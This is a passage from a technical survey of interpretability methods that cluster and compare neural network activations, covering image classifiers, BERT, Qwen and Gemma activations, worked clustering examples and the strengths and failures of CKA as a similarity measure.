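The zebra cluster forms at a distance of 0.50, or λ = 2, and its members leave at 0.29, or λ = 3.48. Each of the three members stays in the cluster over a λ range of 1.48, which gives a total stability of 4.4. The horses are packed more tightly, and their cluster has a stability of 15.2.

In a large dataset, branches split into smaller branches many times, and the user has to decide which level to report. The library's default method, excess of mass, works up from the leaves and keeps a parent cluster if it is more stable than its children combined. Suppose all nine images form one branch of a bigger tree, which split from some car pictures at a distance of 1.2. The parent scores 7.7 and its two children together score 19.7, so excess of mass reports zebras and horses as separate clusters. If the zebras and horses were only 0.3 apart, the six animals alone would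 give the parent a score of 15, against 11.7 for the children, and excess of mass would report a single cluster of animals on grass.

The alternative is to select the leaf clusters regardless of their scores. Bäuerle and colleagues do this because it gives smaller, more uniform clusters, and coarse clusters were hard to understand by eye. *Significance Mode Analysis (SigMA) for hierarchical structures* (2022), an astronomy paper, reports that excess of mass tends to produce clusters that are too large, but that leaf clusters have no guarantee of stability and are highly susceptible to random density fluctuations. According to *Cluster selection strategies*, in the documentation of the related library fast-plscan, leaf clusters depend strongly on the minimum cluster size, and a small minimum can leave most points unclustered.

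This affects how to interpret a NAP, because a leaf is a local peak in density, and small peaks can occur by chance even when the profiles form a continuous spread. Tuononen and colleagues found such a spread in a radio receiver when they re-tested the method in 2025. High dimensions make the problem worse. hdbscan's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that separating dense areas takes more data as the number of dimensions grows. Bäuerle and colleagues reduce the problem by showing the most persistent patterns first in their browsing tool, but patterns far enough down the list are probably due to chance.

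An unclustered photograph can still be meaningful, although the library labels it "noise". It may just be the only one of its kind in the sample. Bäuerle and colleagues left the minimum cluster size at the default of five, so the three zebras in the table would not have formed a pattern.

### What the patterns contained

Bäuerle and colleagues tried the method on five image classifiers. They trained two small ones, one on the handwritten digits of MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The other three, ResNet50, ResNet50 V2 and Inception V3, were pretrained on ImageNet. For these, they summarised each channel by its mean and used 1% of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images by default. Extracting the patterns of one layer took about an hour.

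A 1% sample has only about 12 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With a minimum cluster size of five, a concept specific to one class can appear only if nearly half of those images have closely matching profiles.

The choice of summary changed the results considerably. Keeping the full grids gave the fewest patterns, as expected if the position of an object keeps similar images apart. The mean, with or without the standard deviation, gave the most. In an early layer of Inception V3, the summary also affected how ImageNet's many product photographs with artificial white backgrounds were grouped. With the maximum, or the minimum and maximum, they were grouped with ordinary photographs that had bright areas. The mean put them in three slightly different patterns of their own, and the mean with the standard deviation put most of them in one. The maximum probably did badly because it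 only records that white occurs somewhere in the image.

Using the same activations, changing only the summary changed whether "white background" appeared as one concept in this layer, as three, or as part of a broader concept of brightness. Bäuerle and colleagues recommend the mean for finding many patterns and the mean with the standard deviation for finding the most distinct ones. This is sensible advice for exploration, but it doesn't settle which grouping is right.

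In most layers, using more images also produced more patterns, and finer ones. In the CIFAR-10 network, the training and test images gave broadly similar patterns, including one of red trucks, but a pattern of night scenes appeared only with the training images. ResNet50 V2 produced more patterns than ResNet50, which has the same number of weights but is less accurate. Bäuerle and colleagues speculate that the newer network has learned more or that its architecture explains the difference. Because the number of patterns tends to grow with the number of images, it is an unreliable measure of how much a network has learned, though comparing two networks on the same images is fairer.

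In the first layer of the MNIST network, images of the handwritten digit 1 formed three groups, with strokes leaning left, leaning right or standing straight. The training labels didn't distinguish these groups. But an untrained network might well produce them too, because a first layer does little more than filter the pixels, and its filters respond differently to strokes at different angles. Bäuerle and colleagues don't report testing an untrained network.

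As images pass through successive layers, the groups they belong to seem to become more specific. In the CIFAR-10 network, many dog photographs belonged first to a pattern of animals, then to one of animal heads, and finally to one of dogs, which also included one bird and one horse that the network had misclassified. In ResNet50, a picture of a moving van went from "objects in nature" to "vehicles" to "moving van". These examples were hand-picked, and they show that the groups change from layer to layer but not what in the image causes the change.

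One pattern in a late layer of ResNet50 V2 consisted of images of people holding fish. In the output layer, some of the patterns for fish classes also contained only images of people holding fish. Bäuerle and colleagues then found that almost all the ImageNet training images for "tench", a freshwater fish, showed someone holding the catch, which other researchers had already noticed.

The fish result is the most useful in the study because it led to a fact about the training data that anyone can check. Its implications for the network are less certain. The network may rely on hands and faces to recognise a tench, or it may recognise the fish without them and also detect the people, who are in nearly every picture. The profiles would be similar in both cases. Removing the people from the photographs and checking whether the classification changes would distinguish between these explanations.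 Carter and colleagues used baseball patches for a similar test.

Networks are also hard to compare this way, because a missing pattern is weak evidence that a layer lacks a concept. A different sample or minimum cluster size could make the pattern appear. For the indigo bunting, a small blue bird, Inception V3 had a pattern for plain backgrounds, then one for blue birds, then one for the species. ResNet50 V2 had no blue-bird pattern, and ResNet50 had neither the blue-bird nor the plain-background pattern. Inception V3 classified every image in its final bunting pattern correctly, while ResNet50's final pattern included other species. Bäuerle and colleagues suggest that this mixing of species may be connected to ResNet50's missing patterns.

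Early layers generally gave fewer patterns, and these were harder to interpret. Bäuerle and colleagues suggest that a late layer can describe a dog photograph with a few features, such as grass, fur and a snout, which many dog photographs share. An early layer responds to colours and line segments, and two dog photographs may have few of those in common. They add that a researcher interested in low-level concepts may need to include images with simple patterns and uniform colours. Their explanation is plausible, and it implies a limit on clustering whole profiles. If an image contains twenty low-level features in a unique combination, no other image will have a similar profile, even if the layer represents each feature clearly.

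### Whether people agree on the names

To check that others would see the same concepts, Bäuerle and colleagues removed their own labels from groups of images and asked eight machine-learning practitioners to give each group a short title. Agreement was high. For upright digit 1s, people wrote "straight line" or "straight one". For a series of patterns leading up to the sulphur butterfly, most wrote "animals that can fly" or "winged animals", then "butterflies", then "yellow butterfly". The paper takes its names from these answers, except in the output layers, where it uses the network's prediction.

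Bäuerle and colleagues call the study small and informal, and it is hard to conclude much from it. The participants saw only patterns chosen for the paper's figures and had no other groups to name for comparison, such as images clustered by colour, which might have been just as easy to label. Even perfect agreement would only show that the images have something obvious in common. Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing a named pattern with other tools, such as concept activation vectors. They also note that viewers must work out for themselves which shared feature matters. Methods that highlight the relevant part of an image could help, but those that rely on maximising an activation would need changes to handle a pattern of moderate values.

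They also acknowledge other limits of the method. If the inputs don't include a concept, no pattern will show it, even if the network has learned it. Different subsets of the data can give different patterns. NAPs don't give a complete set of a layer's concepts, and they aren't enough on their own to evaluate a model quantitatively. The paper's case against top-activating examples is likewise an argument with an illustration of six images. It doesn't include an experiment in which people predict a layer's behaviour from patterns and from top examples, as the Tübingen participants did for single units.

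### Clustering the parts of an image

NAPs discard position, so when street scenes share a pattern, we can't tell whether the road or the buildings make their profiles similar. *Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) clusters positions instead of whole images. Its method, NAVE, takes the outputs of one or more layers, enlarges them to a common grid and evens out their scales. Each position's profile is then made up of the values of all channels at that position, across all the chosen layers. K-means groups the positions into a fixed number of clusters, which divide the image into segments.

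The positions can come from one image or from many. Boubekki and colleagues used a network trained on STL-10, a small set of photographs, and grouped the positions from 800 bird pictures into ten clusters with a hierarchical algorithm instead of k-means. One cluster covered mostly backgrounds and another feather patterns. A third contained heads, eyes, tails and long feathers. These look quite different from one another, and Boubekki and colleagues conclude that the network had recognised them all as signs of a bird. The same cluster also included watermarks, so it might partly reflect fine, high-contrast detail.

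Unlike the NAP study, this one has a quantitative test with an untrained network as a control. The test uses photographs in which people have drawn boxes around the objects. NAVE divides each photograph into five clusters, and the researchers pick the segment that best fits one of the boxes. They count a success if the overlap, measured by intersection over union, exceeds 50%. The success rates on the VOC07 collection were as follows:

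| Source of the segments | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Small vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 68.7% |
| Same architecture trained without labels (DINO) | 62.7% |
| Same architecture, untrained | 45.2% |
| Same architecture trained on chest X-rays | 42.8% |
| Larger vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 44.1% |
| SLIC, which segments the image without using the network | 43.1% |

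Using the correct answer to pick the best segment inflates all these numbers, which makes them hard to compare with those of ordinary object-finding methods. Comparisons within the table are fair because every row uses the same selection method. Training on ImageNet, with or without labels, adds roughly 17 to 24 percentage points over random weights, so the clusters reflect something the network learned about objects. But the untrained network still reaches 45%, so a good part of what looks like understanding in a segmented photograph comes from the image itself. The same may be true of the tidy groups in an early-layer NAP.

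Boubekki and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the larger transformer's result: it may have learned spurious concepts, or it may divide objects into smaller parts that NAVE fails to put back together. If the second explanation were right, asking for fewer clusters should help. With three clusters, the larger network rose to 49.6%, but the untrained one rose to 52.6%. Under either explanation, a well-trained network can have profiles that don't group by object.

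It is also unclear whether groups are the best way to describe these profiles. Boubekki and colleagues tried replacing k-means with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the profiles vary most, and assigned each position to its strongest direction. On VOC07, this lowered the success rate from 62.7% to 59.0% for the DINO network but raised it from 65.9% to 68.8% for its successor, DINOv2.

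Boubekki and colleagues then tested whether NAVE would expose a shortcut they had planted. They added a small black box, at a random position, to every chest X-ray of a healthy patient and trained a network to detect pneumonia, which it could do by finding the box and ignoring the lungs. When they trained without augmentation (random alterations of the images that discourage such shortcuts), the clusters picked out the box and no organ except part of the abdomen. When they trained a network with augmentation on the original X-rays, the clusters separated the lungs into upper and lower parts. They show only two X-rays, but they knew what the clusters should reveal because they had planted the shortcut themselves.

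## Clustering the activations of language models

A language model produces one activation profile per token at each layer, much as there is one for each position in an image in NAVE. Fifty thousand documents of about 500 tokens each yield about 25 million profiles per layer. In most current models, a profile also depends on the preceding words, so the word "in" has a different profile almost every time it occurs. A cluster may contain uses of one word, words of one class, or tokens that appear in similar contexts.

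To remove the large common offset described earlier, the two 2026 methods described below subtract a centre μ from each profile a. They then scale the result to length 1:

u = (a − μ) / ‖a − μ‖

Scaling each profile to length 1 discards its magnitude. The squared Euclidean distance between two scaled profiles u and v is 2 − 2cos(u, v), so an algorithm that uses Euclidean distance, such as k-means, groups profiles by angle.

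### Nouns and verbs in a small network

Researchers were clustering the activations of word-predicting networks long before transformers existed. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in a stream of 10,000 two- and three-word sentences, such as "woman smash plate". At each step, the network also received its previous hidden activations, which served as a form of memory. Each of the 29 words in the vocabulary switched on a different input unit, so the input encoding did not make "cat" any more similar to "mouse" than to "smash".

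After training, Elman ran the sentences through the network once more and saved the activations of its 150 hidden units at every word. He averaged these activations over all occurrences of each word and clustered the 29 averages into a tree. Nouns and verbs formed separate branches. The verbs divided according to whether they required a direct object, and the nouns divided into animate and inanimate things. Among the animate nouns, people were separated from animals, and large animals from small ones. These distinctions help the network predict the next word because, for example, dragons smash things in Elman's sentences but mice don't.

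Tony Plate warned Elman that the averaging could produce such a tree by itself. Hidden activations depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same category tend to follow the same kinds of words. The averages for "cat" and "mouse" might therefore be close even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman then clustered all of the more than 27,000 individual profiles. The upper branches stayed the same, and no occurrence of a word landed in another word's branch. That rules out averaging as the cause, but clustering the profiles of an untrained network would test more directly what training contributed.

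Elman also replaced "man" with "zog", a word absent from the network's training data, and ran 10,000 new sentences through the network without further training. "Zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had held. Training had never adjusted the weights from the input unit for "zog", so its position must have come from the preceding words. A cluster can therefore reflect a word's context as much as the word itself.

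### Latent concepts in BERT

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to a 12-layer BERT model. They wanted to find groupings that nobody had listed in advance, whereas earlier studies had mostly checked whether BERT represented categories that linguists already used, such as parts of speech.

They clustered each layer separately, starting with every token in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merging two clusters. At each step, the algorithm picks the merger that adds least to the total squared distance between tokens and their cluster means. With |A| for the number of tokens in cluster A and m_A for their mean, merging A and B costs

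|A| |B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖m_A − m_B‖²

Merging two single tokens at a distance of 1 increases the total squared distance between tokens and their cluster means by 0.5. For two clusters of 100 tokens whose means are the same distance apart, the increase is 50, so large clusters stay separate unless their means are very close. Dalvi and colleagues stopped at 1,000 clusters, after trying two standard ways of choosing the number and finding neither reliable.

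The algorithm needs the distance between every pair of tokens, and storing these distances for 200,000 tokens takes about 400 gigabytes of memory. Dalvi and colleagues therefore cut a news sample of 5 million tokens to about 210,000. They dropped function words such as "the", words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times, so the clusters cover fairly uncommon words and leave out most of what people write.

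Three annotators looked at 279 of the final layer's clusters, along with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 of them (87%) meaningful. Their agreement was reasonable (κ = 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). One cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and its neighbour in the tree contained decimal amounts of money. Land, sea and flying animals had separate clusters. Another cluster contained "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny" along with "mothers" and "granny". It also included "housekeeping" from a sentence that praised welfare staff without indicating anyone's sex, so Dalvi and colleagues interpreted the cluster as a bias that BERT had learned from its training text.

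The criterion behind the 87% was a little lenient, because any shared linguistic property, even a common prefix, counted as making a cluster meaningful. The figure would be more informative alongside a score for randomly assembled groups of words. But the clustering also worked well one level up the tree. Of 187 clusters that annotators considered together with their nearest neighbour, 142 still formed a meaningful group.

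Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with existing categories, counting a match when at least 90% of a cluster's tokens belonged to one category. They found that 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech and 23% matched a pattern of capitalisation. When they merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones, 50% of the clusters matched a tag. BERT thus seems to separate nouns from verbs without following the finer distinctions among the original tags. Clusters based on shared strings of letters were most common in the earliest layers, while grammatical categories appeared mainly in the middle and later layers.

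*On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) applied this procedure to models trained further for a particular task. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) used the procedure's clusters to explain individual predictions. It also clustered the special token that represents the whole sentence in a classification task, so a cluster could contain ordinary words, whole-sentence tokens or both.

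### From hierarchical clustering to k-means

Dalvi and colleagues tried to extend their clusters to new text by assigning each token to the cluster with the nearest mean. This worked badly, which they attributed to the clusters' irregular, non-spherical shapes. A classifier trained on the annotated clusters did better, with a precision of 75% on held-out data.

K-means did at least as well as the hierarchical method, although it also relies on nearest means, when Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) compared the two in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*. They fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech and clustered about 245,000 profiles from its last layer into 600 groups. In 60% of the k-means clusters, at least 95% of the words shared a label, compared with 48% of the hierarchical clusters. Both methods recovered 60% of the labels.

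The comparison is limited because fine-tuning pulls profiles towards the same labels that the test uses. K-means could still do worse on concepts the model wasn't trained to separate, but it is much faster and needs less memory. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) measured the time and memory needed to cluster profiles from Qwen2.5-3B, a language model made by Alibaba. Hierarchical clustering took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens, used 229 gigabytes for 200,000 and failed beyond that. K-means clustered 500,000 tokens in about 7 minutes, using 17.5 gigabytes.

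Yu and colleagues' own method needed only 2.5 gigabytes and took 9 minutes. It trains a small network to replace each profile with the nearest entry in a learned list of vectors, then rebuild the original profile from that entry. Tokens that share an entry form a concept. To test whether a concept mattered to a prediction, the researchers removed its direction from the profile that determines the answer and measured the change in the model's confidence. For RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that they had fine-tuned for each task, the change was between 0.47 and 0.73 across all the clustering methods. For Llama-2-7B, which they only prompted, the change was small, at most about 0.12, though the new method produced the largest change in all three tasks.

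A 2026 post about clustering Qwen2.5 activations says that, to the best of its author's knowledge, no earlier research had used clustering to discover features in large language models. However, Hawasly and colleagues had run k-means on Llama-2 in 2024. *Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters* (2020) had run it on individual tokens from BERT and GPT-2 and found groups much like those of a standard topic model, which sorts words by the subjects they tend to appear with. The post cites Elman, but its author may have missed the later work because it uses the terms "latent concepts" and "topics" rather than "features". The same procedure gave poor clusters for RoBERTa in the 2020 paper, so it does not work well on every model.

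### A tree with 2,048 leaves

The post is still useful because its author clustered far more text than the BERT studies did and kept the common words. The author ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on text from the Pile, a large public collection. They cut each document to 512 tokens and saved the residual stream at layer 20 for every token except the first, which gave nearly 25 million profiles.

1. Centre the profiles, scale them to length 1 and take a random sample of 1 million.
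2. Divide the sample into 64 clusters with k-means.
3. Split each cluster in two, using only the profiles it contains, and repeat until there are 2,048 leaves. This takes five rounds.
4. Assign each of the 25 million profiles to the nearest leaf.

Every leaf has an address that records its path down the tree. Leaf 46.01110, for example, lies in cluster 46 of the original 64, and the five digits after the point record which half it fell into at each split.

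Some of the first 64 clusters correspond to word classes, such as adjectives, verbs and nouns, and others to subjects, such as place names, biomedical terms and drug codes. Cluster 14, the nouns, splits first into physical nouns and social or abstract ones. The physical nouns then split into objects and spaces, and the others into groups and concepts. Cluster 28 has separate leaves for "in" after a verb, in medical contexts and at the start of a sentence. Elman's network made similar distinctions, grouping occurrences of "boy" by whether the word began or ended a sentence.

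One can also search for a sequence of leaves. For example, searching for the leaf for "was" and "were", then a leaf for verbs like "inaugurated", then the leaf for "in" after a verb finds the expected passages. The author reports that such sequences very often give coherent results.

Many splits don't make sense, however. The verb cluster divides into two halves that both contain "is", "was", "are" and "be", and other splits isolate a single word. Such splits are predictable because k-means with k set to 2 always returns two groups, even when there is no gap between them. If the verbs form one continuous spread, k-means still cuts it somewhere, perhaps by the subject of the document, and the same verb ends up on both sides. HDBSCAN could have left such a cluster whole. A split is therefore some evidence of structure only if it makes sense, like the one between physical and abstract nouns.

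The tool for browsing the tree ranks examples by how close they are to the cluster's centre. An average leaf holds about 12,000 profiles, so a person looking at the first twenty sees only its most typical members. Top-activating examples have the same limitation.

### Exemplar Partitioning

Hawasly and colleagues also tested an older shortcut called the leaders algorithm. It passes through the data once, and each point either joins an earlier leader that is close enough or becomes a new leader. They used it to thin out large datasets before hierarchical clustering. In Exemplar Partitioning, Rumbelow keeps the leaders as the final result and calls them exemplars. The user sets a distance threshold, and the data then determine the number of clusters.

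The method first reads a calibration sample to find the centre. It scales every activation in the sample to length 1, averages the results and scales that average to length 1, which gives a direction û. The centre lies along this direction, as far out as the activations reach on average:

μ = mean(a · û) û

Each activation has equal weight in the average direction, so a few very long ones can't determine it. All later steps use the centred, scaled activations and measure distance as 1 minus cosine similarity.

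The threshold comes from the same sample. The user picks a percentile p, and the method finds the distance that p% of the pairs in a batch fall below, averaged over batches. With p at 10, two activations count as close if they are nearer to each other than about nine pairs in ten. Rumbelow built the following dictionaries, as she calls the finished sets of regions, from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google:

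| p | Regions | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 203 | 344,000 |
| 8 | 325 | 475,000 |
| 4 | 1,193 | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 5,129 | 5.0 million |
| 1 | 20,295 | 15.1 million |

A percentile is easier to reuse across layers than a fixed distance, but the same percentile doesn't always give the same level of detail. At layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of the model, p = 1 gave 5,796 regions, barely more than p = 2 gave at layer 12.

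Once the centre and threshold are fixed, the method streams text through the model. Each activation joins the region of its nearest exemplar if the distance between them is within the threshold, and otherwise becomes the exemplar of a new region. In practice, the program first compares a whole batch of activations with the existing exemplars, then applies the same rule among those that matched none.

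The dictionary stops growing when a full batch, normally 16,384 activations, produces no new exemplar. Rumbelow acknowledges that later text could still create new regions. A kind of token that occurs once in 50,000 tokens would be missing from a batch 72% of the time, so the dictionary can easily stop growing before it has regions for rare kinds of token.

The stopping rule also makes it harder to compare domains by their number of regions. With a threshold calibrated on the Pile, Rumbelow found that chat text filled 89 regions at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, mathematics 54 and code 42. She suggests that the count may measure how many distinct regions the model uses for a domain. But the builds stopped after different amounts of text, which may explain some of the difference. At layer 4, the code build stopped after 13,755 activations and the mathematics build after 46,573.

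### The same stream in two orders

Five vectors of length 1 are enough to show how the rule works and where it is fragile. These lie in a plane, so a single angle describes each one:

| Vector | Coordinates | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1.00, 0.00) | 0° |
| B | (0.94, 0.34) | 20° |
| C | (0.79, 0.62) | 38° |
| D | (0.50, 0.87) | 60° |
| E | (0.17, 0.98) | 80° |

Suppose the threshold is a cosine distance of 0.094, or an angle of 25°. Four of the ten pairs are closer than that, so p is roughly 40. The vectors arrive first in alphabetical order and then in the order B, D, A, C, E.

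| Step | Alphabetical order | Order B, D, A, C, E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A starts a region | B starts a region |
| 2 | B joins A, 20° away | D starts a region, 40° from B |
| 3 | C starts a region, 38° from A | A joins B, 20° away |
| 4 | D joins C, 22° away | C joins B, 18° away |
| 5 | E starts a region, 42° from C | E joins D, 20° away |
| Regions | {A, B}, {C, D}, {E} | {A, B, C}, {D, E} |

The same five vectors form three regions when processed in one order and two in the other. C and D share a region only with the first order.

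After the alphabetical build, the method assigns each activation to its nearest exemplar, so the membership counts recorded during the build can differ from those the finished dictionary would give for the same data. B joined A's region when A was the only exemplar, but B is 20° from A and 18° from C, which was added later. The finished dictionary would therefore assign B to C's region. Likewise, D would move from C's region to E's.

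The order matters most when vectors are evenly spread, as they are here. If A and B were 2° apart and C, D and E formed an equally tight group 60° away, every order would give the same two regions. Rumbelow has a method for predicting, from a single build, which regions are likely to reappear if the order changes.

### Why the exemplars stay fixed

Most one-pass clustering methods represent each region by the running mean of its members. Rumbelow tried this and often got enormous regions that took in most of the stream. If the five vectors arrived in alphabetical order, B would move the first region's mean from 0° to 10°. If C were at 34° instead of 38°, it would then be close enough to join, although it is more than 25° from A. The mean would move to 18°, and the region would accept anything up to 43°. As a region takes in more varied members, its mean approaches the average of all the data,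 so still more vectors are close enough to join.

A mean also may not resemble any activation the model produces, whereas an exemplar is a real activation, which makes it easier to interpret. Each exemplar comes with the prompt that produced it, so a researcher can find where the same prompt falls in another layer or model.

The method also calculates each region's mean, but only to describe the region. It adds up the members' vectors and scales the sum to length 1. The region's coherence is the length of the unscaled sum divided by the number of members. It is 1 if all members point the same way and falls as they spread out. In the second order, region {A, B, C} has its mean at 19°, very close to its exemplar B, and a coherence of 0.96. In the alphabetical order, region {A, B} has its mean at 10°, halfway between its two members. An exemplar can thus lie at the edge of its own region, because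 it is simply the first member to arrive.

### Reading an activation from the dictionary

A finished dictionary can describe a new activation by its nearest region, its n nearest regions, or its distance to every exemplar. Unlike HDBSCAN, none of these methods leaves any activation unclustered, so even one far from every exemplar has a nearest region. The full set of distances would at least show how poor the match was.

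Rumbelow compared the readouts on short prompts such as "40 (blue) red", using the activation at the last token. A coarse dictionary had three regions, one each for red, blue and yellow as the final colour. For this prompt, the activation was nearest to the red region, then to blue (the colour in brackets), and furthest from yellow, which doesn't appear. The simplest readout would have reported only red, even though the activation also contained information about blue. For other prompts of this form, the final colour's region was also the nearest and the absent colour's the furthest.

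## Comparing profiles between units, layers and models

Neural activation patterns, BERT's latent concepts and exemplar regions are all groups of rows in the activation table, where each row is an input. Researchers can also group the columns to find units that respond alike, or compare two whole tables to find out whether two layers or models organise the same inputs in the same way. None of these methods requires a list of concepts in advance.

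### Grouping units that respond alike

Networks often have several units that detect nearly the same thing. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) groups such units within each layer of GoogLeNet, so that a user sees one "dog face" cluster instead of several separate units.

The first step is to find the 200 images, out of 1.2 million, that activate each unit most. Two units count as similar if their sets of top images have a high intersection over union, the measure Network Dissection applies to masks.

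Comparing every pair of units would be slow, so the tool uses random hashing, which tends to put similar units in the same bucket. With the settings that Park and colleagues chose, two units that share 36 of their 200 top images have about an 86% chance of ending up in the same bucket, and two that share 20 have about a 25% chance. Two unrelated units would usually share no top images.

Units for cars and units for roads share many top images, because cars are usually on roads. The second step therefore checks where in an image the units are active. It samples up to 100 of the group's top images, marks every position where a unit's activation is above zero, and keeps two units together if their marked areas overlap heavily in at least one image.

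In the zebra table, the grass and sky units have the same top image, the lawn, so the first step would group them. The second step would separate them, because grass and sky are in different parts of the picture. The method doesn't find the zebras, because it looks for groups of units rather than groups of inputs.

Park and colleagues tested the groups on 244 crowd workers, who made 3,374 judgements. The workers saw example image patches for six units and picked the ones that belonged together, if any. In most sets, five units came from one group and the sixth was an outsider. Workers wrongly included the outsider 12% of the time when the tool had made the group and 6% when a person had. In sets of six random units, the rate of false inclusions was 31%. Workers also described the groups. Two descriptions of the same group had an average similarity of 0.51 for the tool's groups and 0.59 for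 the hand-picked ones, compared with 0.30 for descriptions of different groups.

The tool's good result is partly due to the test's design, because the patches show what activates each unit most and the tool had grouped units that share top images. The test doesn't show that the units respond alike to weaker inputs, or that they do the same job in the network. Park and colleagues suggest removing units and tracking the network's accuracy, which would show whether the units in a group are redundant.

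A single map of the units from all layers places units close together if they often share top images. A few units that detect watermarks ended up far from everything else. Watermarks can appear on photographs of anything, so these units regularly share top images only with one another. The map revealed this group without anyone having to look for watermarks. But it can't split a polysemantic unit. GoogLeNet's unit for cats and cars gets a single position, even though it belongs partly with the cat units and partly with the car units.

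### Comparing whole layers

Columns are harder to compare across networks, because the twelfth unit of one network may have nothing to do with the twelfth unit of another, and the layers may differ in size. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains and use representational similarity analysis to get around it. They show two brains the same inputs, calculate how similar each brain's responses are for every pair of inputs, and compare the two tables of similarities. Both tables have one row and one column per input, regardless of the number of neurons. The method can also compare a brain with a neural network.

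Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing networks in this way. In its usual, linear version, the researcher first subtracts each unit's average, then computes the dot product of the profiles of every pair of inputs i and j. This gives a table K for one layer and a table L for the other. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, each treated as one long list of numbers:

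CKA = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / √( Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ² )

The score runs from 0 to 1. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that linear CKA is equivalent to a form of representational similarity analysis under certain conditions.

Suppose two layers, A and B, each have two units and process the same four pictures. In both layers, one unit responds to animals. The other unit responds to stripes in A and to bright backgrounds in B.

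| Image | A: animal | A: stripes | B: animal | B: bright background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Horse | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Striped shirt | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Plain shirt | −3 | −1 | −3 | 1 |

Every column already averages zero. The dot product of the zebra and the horse is 9 − 1 = 8 in both layers. For the zebra and the striped shirt, it is −9 + 1 = −8 in layer A and −9 − 1 = −10 in layer B. Each layer's table of dot products has 16 entries. Multiplying the matching entries of the two tables and summing the products gives 1,296, and the squared entries of either table sum to 1,312. CKA is therefore 1,296/1,312, or 0.99.

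This score is almost perfect, even though the two layers share only one of their two concepts. The animal unit varies three times as much as the others. The dot products square that ratio and CKA squares it again, so animals count 81 times as much as stripes. If the animal columns ran from −1 to 1 like the rest, the score would be 0.5. CKA also doesn't distinguish a layer whose units each respond to one concept from a layer with polysemantic units. Rotating layer A by 45 degrees would mix animals and stripes in both units, but the rotated layer would still score exactly 1 against the original.

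Kornblith and colleagues chose these properties on purpose. They show that a measure ignoring all stretching and squashing of the activation space gives the same score to every layer with at least as many independent units as there are inputs, which makes it useless for wide layers. They also argue that the directions with the most variation deserve more weight, because these directions are similar across networks trained from different random starting weights.

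Their main test supports this. They trained ten copies of a small image classifier from different random weights, then took each layer of one copy and looked for the most similar layer in another. The correct match is the layer at the same depth. CKA found it 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and methods based on canonical correlation, a popular alternative, at most 15.1%. On transformers, however, all the measures did reasonably well, and linear CKA was not the best.

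Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA to show that a network had too many layers. When they made the classifier eight times deeper, more than half of its layers had representations very similar to the last layer's. Classifiers trained on the output of each layer confirmed that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. A single similarity score is enough for questions like this, which are about layers rather than concepts.

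### What one score can hide

The 0.99 in the example comes from an invented table, but real layers can behave similarly. Kornblith and colleagues found that two trained copies of a network shared mainly the directions with the most variation, and that these were far fewer than the layer's dimensions. In the last hidden layer, which has 64 units, the copies shared about ten directions, which is also the number of classes in the dataset. A high score there may mean little more than that both networks separate the classes.

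*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) collects several failures of CKA. In one, Ding and colleagues removed the directions with little variation from a layer's activations. CKA hardly changed, even when classifiers trained on the remaining activations became significantly less accurate. A concept can therefore matter to a task and still barely affect CKA, as stripes did in the example.

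Davari and colleagues also compared three image networks: one trained normally, one trained to memorise random labels, and one untrained. Their early layers had high similarity scores, although their filters looked very different and weren't equally useful. As with the groups of handwritten 1s, much of the similarity may come from the images themselves. Kornblith and colleagues had found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks, so the result seems to depend on the set-up.

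CKA can also be low when little of importance differs. Davari and colleagues copied a layer's profiles for 10,000 images and moved a subset of them together, in a direction that didn't change how a linear classifier would sort them. The same classifier still got over 90% of both versions right, but CKA between them soon fell to nearly zero. Moving just one profile could also lower the score drastically, but only if it was moved a long way. When one profile is far from the rest, its dot products are much larger than all the others in the table, so the score depends mostly on them.

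Davari and colleagues exploited this by retraining a network to change the CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs. They could make all the layers look alike, or all different, and accuracy only fell from 85.9% to about 85.5%. They also made the grid of scores form a picture of a Christmas tree. In the network whose layers had come to look alike, the activations for part of one class had moved away from those for all the other images. Something similar can happen without deliberate retraining. They cite a study of large image networks in which a few dominant images caused the high scores between later layers.

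According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), two models can have low CKA even when all the distances between inputs fall in the same order in both, so that every input has the same nearest neighbours. This matters for the clustering methods described above, since many of them depend on which inputs are close together.

One partial remedy, recommended by Davari and colleagues, is to use several measures together. Another is to use enough inputs. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA became stable at 10,000 images, while a version that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) gives each input its own score, based roughly on whether it has the same neighbours in both models. A researcher could use these scores to find the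 inputs that the models treat differently, but would still have to work out what those inputs have in common.

### Matching regions through shared prompts

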